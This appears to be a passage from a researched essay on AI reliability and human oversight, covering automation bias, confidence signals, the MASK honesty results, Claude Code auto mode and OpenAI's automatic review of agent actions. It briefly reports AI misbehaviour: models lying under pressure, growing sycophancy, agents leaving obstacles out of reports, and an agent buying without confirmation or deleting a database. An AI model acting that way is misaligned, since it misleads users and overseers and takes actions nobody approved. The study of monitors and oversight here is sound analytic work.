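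A doctor may accept a wrong AI suggestion in one case and overrule a right one in the next, and a good confidence signal could reduce both mistakes. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of the field, found only two studies that showed doctors how certain the AI was. In one, the information improved diagnoses overall but worsened them when the AI expressed high certainty. In the other, explanations of uncertain recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

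### When better AI means less checking

Psychologists studied these problems in aviation long before chatbots. Automation bias is accepting a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, and automation complacency is failing to look for that evidence. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do several tasks in a flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine. People missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the engine was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. An office worker who reviews a dependable AI between other duties faces both conditions that made failures harder to catch, constant reliability and competing tasks.

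In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua shows that even a rational reviewer might check a better AI less. In his model, a careful check always leads to the right decision but takes effort, so people check only when the AI is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose checking is worth the effort only if the AI is wrong more than 10% of the time. If it is wrong 12% of the time, the reviewer checks everything and makes no mistakes. If it improves to 8%, the reviewer stops checking and 8% of decisions are wrong, so the better AI leads to worse decisions, though it saves the reviewer a lot of work.

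He tested the idea by hiring 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. The applications used records of real people whose maths scores he knew. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback before judging the 32 that counted. The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

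| AI's own accuracy | Recruiter's accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

The one-point advantage of recruiters with the worse AI over those with the better one could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the gap was larger but still only borderline statistically significant. The difference in time spent is much clearer. But recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the result might equally mean that a mediocre AI makes people work harder.

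Recruiters with the high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than recruiters without AI, although a book by Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, says they made worse decisions than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all". They did about 11 points worse than their AI would have done alone, so a company that cared only about accuracy would have let the AI, which was 85% accurate, decide. Recruiters with a perfect AI overruled it often enough to get 15% of decisions wrong. The experiment is better evidence that people add little to a good AI than that good AI harms their judgment.

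Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching images like those from a baggage scanner missed a much larger share of the targets when few images contained one. A confidence signal can counteract this by singling out a small group of answers that contains most of the errors, so that errors are common within that group.

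In an invented example, a reviewer gets 1,000 answers, and a careful check always reveals an error. An old model makes 200 errors, so the reviewer checks 70% of its answers. A new model makes 40, so they check only 20%. A calibrated signal then separates doubtful answers from confident ones:

- The old model has 250 doubtful answers with 40% confidence, of which 150 are wrong, and 750 confident ones, of which 50 are wrong.
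- The new model has 60 doubtful answers with 50% confidence, of which 30 are wrong, and 940 confident ones, of which 10 are wrong.

The reviewer checks 90% of the doubtful answers from either model, but only 30% of the old model's confident answers and 10% of the new one's.

| Model | Signal | Careful checks | Errors accepted | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | No | 700 | 60 of 200 | 30% |
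| Old | Yes | 450 | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| New | No | 200 | 32 of 40 | 80% |
| New | Yes | 148 | 12 of 40 | 30% |

Without a signal, switching to the new model raises overreliance from 30% to 80%, though fewer errors get through in total. The signal brings overreliance back to 30% and reduces the reviewer's work somewhat. The model was confident about nine of the 12 remaining errors.

A poor confidence signal can cause reviewers to miss more errors. If it marked only 60 of the old model's 200 errors as doubtful and the reviewer trusted it just as much, 104 errors would get through, compared with 60 without a signal.

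### When the features help

A confidence signal helps reviewers catch errors only if it separates wrong answers from right ones and the reviewers have some way to resolve the doubtful cases. The game with the AI Marvin met both conditions when Marvin was well calibrated. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, the signal was overconfident, and the questions were so hard that one participant who reported checking carefully with web searches still got only half of them right.

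The effort of checking matters just as much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. This is a problem for long summaries and large code changes, where readers most need help. An automatic test or a quotation beside the claim makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile even when errors are rare.

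Expertise helps particularly when the AI's advice is wrong, because experts were less likely to follow it, according to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. But in the endoscopy study, experienced examiners were also more reluctant to trust the AI when it was right, and Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters benefited less from the perfect AI than the others did. An organisation that assigns experts to review a very accurate system may therefore lose some of the system's correct answers, unless the confidence signal also persuades the experts to accept high-confidence answers.

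A plain warning may help as well. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 students classified images of tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest were told nothing. The paper concludes that warning people about errors makes them less likely to pick up the AI's bias. A warning takes little effort to add, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide which answers to check because it is the same for every answer.

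### What short tasks leave out

Researchers plant many errors because waiting for real ones would take too long. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, someone who answers eight questions will probably see no errors. Seeing ten would take about 500 questions, or 25 hours at three minutes each. So most of these experiments use an AI that is wrong on 30% to 50% of cases, which keeps people more alert than a good product would. Short online tasks are least able to measure the effect of rare errors, which matters most for the newest models.

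Months of use could make people better or worse at catching errors. A reviewer might learn which kinds of answer to distrust, as Marvin's players did with constant feedback. But *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that even doctors struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. Medical Economics mentions that this has already happened to endoscopists who worked with AI. A confidence signal might speed up that loss by leaving reviewers fewer cases to practise on, or slow it by giving them the hard ones.

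Participants in online studies also have little at stake. A doctor who signs a prescription knows the patient's history and may face a lawsuit, so they might check much more than somebody paid $12 an hour to answer medical questions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot beforehand and those of other doctors. This is mildly reassuring, because the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments, but the result would be the same if they had ignored the chatbot altogether.

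Records of ordinary conversations can't fill this gap because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they document what users say next but not what they privately believe or later decide. A company could learn more by planting known errors in its reviewers' normal work for several months and showing a confidence signal to half of the reviewers. Before the work went out, the company would remove any planted errors that the reviewers had missed. Airports already do something similar by inserting fake weapon images into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice.

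## Correlation studies and deployment data: who gains from each kind of reliability

A reviewer may misread or ignore a confidence score, but a program can compare it with a threshold every time. A feature that labs add to help reviewers could therefore help unattended software more. This depends on the feature, since a link to a court judgment is of little use to a program that can't tell whether the judgment supports the argument.

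It also matters whether larger models would have brought the improvement anyway, because customers then change very little by asking for it.

### The Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked which safety measures rise as models become more capable. They use the title term to mean presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the weights that best spread the models out along a single line:

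capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The capabilities score captured 71% of the variation in the models' results. The researchers then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety measure, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The result, Spearman's correlation, is 100% for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −100% for reversed ones. Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, and the researchers called anything below 40% low.

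The calibration measures were compared with the models' accuracy on the same questions instead of the capabilities score. A positive correlation in the table means better models were also safer on that measure.

| Safety measure | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | Capabilities score | 81.2% |
| Resisting sycophancy | Capabilities score | −66.8% |
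| Brier score | Accuracy | 95.5% |
| Calibration error | Accuracy | 20.1% |

Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong, rose as models became more capable, so a lab could raise its score just by training a larger model. But sycophancy got worse as models became more capable.

The two calibration measures gave opposite answers because the Brier score contains more than calibration. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts. If c is a stated confidence and a is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, then

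Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

The Brier score, where lower is better, adds the squared calibration error to a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 65% of the time and always states 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.228. A model that is right 95% of the time but always states 80% is off by 15 points, yet it scores 0.07. A lab that reported the Brier score as a measure of calibration would therefore get credit for accuracy.

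But the second part also shrinks when a model separates its good answers from its bad ones, which is what a reviewer needs. The model with 60 confident answers and 40 doubtful ones, also right 65% of the time, scores 0.093. This sorting is the most useful part of a confidence signal, but the measure that hardly depends on capability leaves it out, and the other measure mixes it with accuracy. The study therefore can't show whether sorting improves as models get better.

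The correlations also don't show who gains. A high correlation suggests that a property will improve without anyone asking for it, though overseers may still benefit. If the correlation is low, somebody probably has to work on the property separately, but it could still mainly help agents. In a comment on *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, one of the study's authors notes that a high correlation means less if all the models score about the same. If scores ran only from 40 to 44 in exact order of capability, the correlation would be perfect, yet a targeted fix might raise them to 80.

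### What later studies add

The models in *Safetywashing* are from 2024 or earlier. Later work suggests that accuracy kept rising with scale while honesty did not. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) used neutral questions to establish which answer a model gave consistently, then pressured the model to say something else. If the model contradicted its earlier answer, that counted as a lie. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty.

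The scoring may exaggerate the decline, because a model counts as lying only if it contradicts an answer it otherwise gives consistently, and larger models gave consistent answers more often. Still, the result gives no evidence that making a model larger also makes it more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously as agents, likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk ranking of frontier models whose six measures include MASK and a test of overconfidence. Ren and several of his colleagues worked at the same organisation.

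How often a model declines to answer also varies independently of how much it knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, answered 38.8% of questions correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined almost a third of the questions and Gemma hardly any. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half, which the researchers consider too many to be useful. Jackson and colleagues found a similar mismatch among larger models. MiniMax M2 ranked highly overall but guessed often, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did well on their net score despite a weaker reputation.

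Longer reasoning can't replace missing knowledge either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) proves a limit for questions with m equally plausible answers:

share wrong ≥ share answered − (I + ln 2)/ln m

I is the information the model already has about the right answer. For a stranger's birthday, m is 365 and I is 0, so the last term is 0.12. If a model answers 90% of such questions and can't look anything up, it gives wrong answers to at least 78% of all the questions, however long it reasons.

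The evidence on calibration is mixed. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which measures confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its exact words, found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in the settings where its theory predicts good calibration. Overconfidence must still shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, because a model that is right 95% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most five points on average. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tests whether models are as uncertain when generating text as their predictions of real text imply they should be. The error fell so slowly as base models grew that cutting it to a tenth would take about ten billion times as much training data.

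Agents' ratings of their own work are better calibrated in newer models. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that the ratings improved because labs deliberately trained for calibration, but they can't confirm this, since labs don't publish their training methods.

All these correlations can change a lot with the choice of models and metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on agent safety benchmarks. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless had a correlation with general knowledge of 0.85 among the first nine models, but 0.16 among 20. On the same benchmark, a measure that also counted dangerous records had a correlation of 0.71. Someone arguing that a safety property is just capability, or that it isn't, can probably find a metric and a set of models that support the claim.

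### Seven kinds of reliability

The table combines these findings with the evidence on how people and programs use each property. The last column is a judgement about current products.

| Property | Does a person have to read it? | Can software use it? | Does it rise with capability? | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer factual errors | No | Yes, in every later step | Yes, strongly | Unattended agents |
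| Calibration | No | Yes, with a threshold | Weakly, except near perfect accuracy | Whoever gets the doubtful cases |
| Abstention | No | Yes, by passing the case on | Little | Whoever gets the declined cases |
| Checkable sources | Usually | Partly | Unclear | People |
| Consistency | No | Yes | Little | Unattended agents |
| Recovery from mistakes | No | Yes | Probably | Unattended agents |
| Honest reports of failure | Usually | Partly | No sign of it | People |

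Fewer errors help everyone, but they help agents more because errors compound over a long task.

Citing sources is the best candidate for a feature that helps people more than software agents. Software can easily confirm that a quotation exists but is worse at judging whether it supports a claim, as the false alarms from the GPT-5 citation checker showed. People could lose this advantage as checkers improve, since an agent that could judge legal support as well as a lawyer would use citations to correct its own drafts.

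Consistency mostly helps automation. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five. A person reviewing each refund could correct the inconsistent decisions, but an airline without reviewers needs the agent itself to be consistent. Reviewers also gain something when agents work in a regular order. In the tests, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different sequence, which makes their work harder to audit and undo.

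To test recovery, the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, and most models did nearly as well as before. This doesn't show that agents can notice their own mistakes, because a failed tool produces an obvious error message. When a website is down, a good research agent tries another source and mentions the gap in its report. Trying another source lets it finish without help, while mentioning the gap mainly helps the reader, who may know that the missing website was the only one that mattered. A second agent could read the report and try again, but it might not know how important that website was.

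MASK is only indirect evidence about such reports, because it tests whether models lie under pressure, not whether they leave things out at work. But OpenAI's more capable GPT-6.2 models left out obstacles more often, which also suggests that greater capability doesn't by itself make reports more honest.

The table doesn't show who gains from calibration and abstention, because a flagged step in a long task may go to a person or to a larger model. Research projects using decision models have mostly sent it to the larger model, but only records of real use can show which is more common.

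### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code, its programming agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

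Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift in supervision from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000, users gave Claude missing technical context or corrected it in 32% of cases, and interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude or add context in about 3% of turns. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start, in which case the figures reflect who kept using it rather than a change in anyone's behavior.

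Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. The increase was steady and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, so people's trust, habits and choice of projects also limited how long Claude worked alone.

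Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. We would expect this if people supervise agents less as the agents improve, but Anthropic's staff were also learning to use the tool. They are also not typical users, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

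In data from Anthropic's API, people appeared to supervise agents less on harder work. They were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The true figures may be lower, since Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Overall, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half of all calls came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent, so we can infer little from the averages about agents in hospitals or banks.

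### When software gives the approval

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans, having decided that asking users to approve every action wasn't working. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and potentially harmful, now approves actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many approved out of habit. By contrast, Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, relays that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Some of those rejections will reflect a preference for another approach rather than an error in the plan, but users engage more with one substantial decision than with many small ones.

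Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command (Willison, 2026). Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of them. Testers may be more careful with their own files than with a stranger's, and Anthropic sells the product, so Willison wants more independent confirmation of its security claims. Still, the gap is large enough that manual approval was probably the weaker safeguard against obvious dangers.

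The gain could still disappear if people let agents do much more. Out of 100 dangerous commands like these, about 86 would get past the testers and 11 past auto mode. If auto mode led people to run nearly eight times as many actions, with the same share of dangerous ones, as many dangerous commands would get through as before. The increase reported so far is much smaller. Anthropic says business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and part of that difference may be because keener programmers adopted it first.

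OpenAI made a similar change to its own coding agent, Codex, in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that sessions with automatic review stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. In their example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area and needed no approval. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. Most Codex desktop use inside OpenAI, measured in tokens, already ran this way.

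A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 720 requests would need two hours. With only three requests, they could examine each one properly, but they would never see the 713 actions that the reviewing agent approved. The illustration doesn't show how many of those a careful person would have stopped.

### The acceleration argument

The argument that demand for reliability mainly speeds up AI can be set out in four premises:

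1. Unreliability is a main reason why organisations keep people checking AI's work.
2. When models become more reliable, organisations remove checks or give the models more to do.
3. Customer demand makes models more reliable than they would otherwise be.
4. The extra unattended work outweighs what overseers gain.

The claim that unreliability holds AI back has good support. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limited their agents because of unreliability, and Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which it was the most common concern about AI. Rabanser and colleagues also describe measuring reliability as "a basis for accelerating model development, not a distraction from it", a striking statement from advocates of reliability and one that critics could quote almost unchanged.

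Organisations seem to check less as agents improve, but better models are only part of the reason. Claude Code users used automatic approval more as they gained experience, and Anthropic's change of default affected people who had made no decision. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, says that reviewing every command "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. That also gives companies a reason to remove the reviewer, even if the model hasn't improved.

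The premise about customer demand is the weakest. Factual accuracy helps agents a great deal, but it also rises with scale, so labs would probably deliver most of it even if customers never complained about invented facts. Demand is more likely to affect properties that don't come with scale, such as abstention and honest reports, and these help people at least as much as they help agents. Critics who say that reliability is mostly capability therefore weaken their own case against customers, because customers can't be responsible for improvements that would have happened anyway.

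Consistency is the main exception. It mainly helps agents that run unattended, and it doesn't reliably improve with capability, so a lab that achieves it probably worked on it deliberately. Customers who want to automate want it most. The acceleration argument therefore applies much more strongly to an airline's demand that every refund be handled identically than to a lawyer's demand for real citations.

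Auto mode probably stops more dangerous commands than tired users do, but it also lets Claude work longer unattended. Nobody has measured whether the extra unattended work outweighs the gain to overseers.

### Does caution hold agents back?

Defenders of the optimistic claim note that some kinds of reliability lower a model's scores on capability tests. The simple fix for hallucination that Kalai and colleagues tested lowered all four models' accuracy. Source links take time to produce and don't raise the score on a test that grades only the final answer. It would be odd to call reliability work acceleration if it makes a model look less capable.

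But work can be easier to automate with a model that has a lower score. Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds, and each correct one saves the company $1 while each wrong one costs it $5. An agent that gets 80 right and 20 wrong loses $20, so the company wouldn't let it work alone. A more cautious agent that gets 75 right and 5 wrong, and passes 20 to the existing staff, saves $50. The company can use this agent despite its lower accuracy. So the reply shows that labs sacrifice something for caution, but not that caution slows deployment. Passing 20 refunds to staff still allows more oversight than having an agent handle all 100.

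### Would people use unreliable agents anyway?

If companies would deploy agents whether or not they were reliable, making them reliable mostly prevents harm. There is plenty of evidence that people don't wait for reliability. Even new users of Claude Code ran a fifth of their sessions without manual approval. Besides the deleted Replit database, Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation and that a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the testers approved a dangerous command while nominally supervising. Without a reliable agent, many programmers would use an unreliable one and approve its requests without reading them.

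This reply is strongest for programming, where agents are already common, and weaker for fields that have hardly started using them. Anthropic suggests that people may be slower to trust agents in law, medicine and finance because the work takes a lot of effort to check. More reliable agents could spread into those fields, where a missed error does more damage than a bug in a test version of a program. Rabanser and colleagues warn that organisations could use good reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too early. They also note that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user never wanted.

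### Who answers when an agent asks for help?

An agent that recognises its own uncertainty can ask a person to step in, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to do this. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, to ask about a vague request 13% of the time, and to ask for approval before acting 11% of the time.

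Anthropic admits that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments. A better test would compare how often Claude made mistakes when it asked and when it didn't. If it mostly asked about easy matters and went ahead without asking on the steps it got wrong, asking more questions would not help. Users reject 39% of plans, which is more encouraging because it suggests that people use their judgement when an agent asks them about something that matters.

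Critics can answer that software can respond to the same signals, for example by calling a stronger model when confidence is low. That model may miss what the agent missed, but calling it doesn't interrupt anyone.

A lab decides much of this when it chooses its default settings. Anthropic at first left auto mode off for enterprise customers so that their administrators could review the change, but planned to turn it on within a month. In OpenAI's illustration, the agent kept working after four of the seven rejections without asking anyone. The company could have sent all seven to the user, which would have meant four more decisions for the user out of 10,000 actions.
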